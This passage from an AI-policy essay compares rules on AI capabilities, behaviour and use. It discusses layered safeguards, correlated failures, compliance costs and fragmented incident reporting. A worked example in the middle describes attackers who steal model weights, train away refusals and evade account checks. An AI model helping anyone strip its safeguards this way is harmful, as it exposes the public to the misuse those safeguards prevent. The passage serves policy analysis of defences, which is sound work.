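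The two sides are closer than their priorities suggest. Türk, whose office defends human rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over it. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview about the Global Call, mentions engineered pandemics and human rights violations together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety, lists AI-assisted coups as a safety risk, though a coup would be as much a disaster for human rights as mass surveillance.

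Capability and use rules also apply mostly to different people, so a government could pursue both. Regulators who test models need different skills from judges who supervise the police. The two kinds of rule compete mainly for diplomats' time and public attention, especially in an international agreement with room for only a few items.

### Several rules for one risk

Since each kind of rule has gaps, governments could apply several to the same risk. To reduce pandemic risk, they might require developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of publicly available models, deployers to block requests for it, and laboratories to restrict their most sensitive data. Criminal law would still punish attackers. Similarly, the World Economic Forum council recommends backing up behavior rules with built-in safeguards in case a developer's proof of safety turns out to be wrong.

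Safety engineers often picture such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, argues that safety science has moved beyond this model because it assumes that failures are random, when real failures often share a cause.

Suppose a model's refusals and a company's account checks each stop 90% of attacks. If they failed independently, 1% of attacks would succeed. But if 5% of attackers had stolen the model's weights, they could train away the refusals and avoid the account checks, so about 6% of all attacks would succeed. A third safeguard on the company's servers would not help against these attackers, but keeping the knowledge needed for an attack out of the model would, because a stolen copy would lack it too. Adding a rule is therefore most worthwhile when it protects against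 a failure that defeats the others.

Complying with capability, behavior and use prohibitions together takes money and time. A university team adapting a biology model might need a license for its data, a capability test, a review of the model's refusals and a record of each user's purpose. A large company can hire staff for this, but a small laboratory may abandon the project.

Responsibility can also become diluted when developers, deployers and users each have only a partial duty, because each can assume that someone else will catch the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risks.

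Schwab and colleagues found a related gap in reporting. Every incident-reporting duty in their twenty jurisdictions covers only matters within a single organization's control, and no law creates a body to combine the reports. If the same failure appeared in several models, each company might report a minor problem and nobody would see the pattern. More layers would produce more partial reports. Some financial regulators already require firms to combine incidents and look for common causes, and an AI regulator could do the same across companies.

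Additional rules dilute responsibility less when they support one main rule. The registration that IDAIS proposes, for example, would help a regulator know where to look without making anyone else responsible for a breach. For pandemics, the main duty could rest with the developer even if others had to help. For mass surveillance, it should rest with the government agency that runs the system. A ban on face recognition software would add cost without making that agency easier to hold to account.
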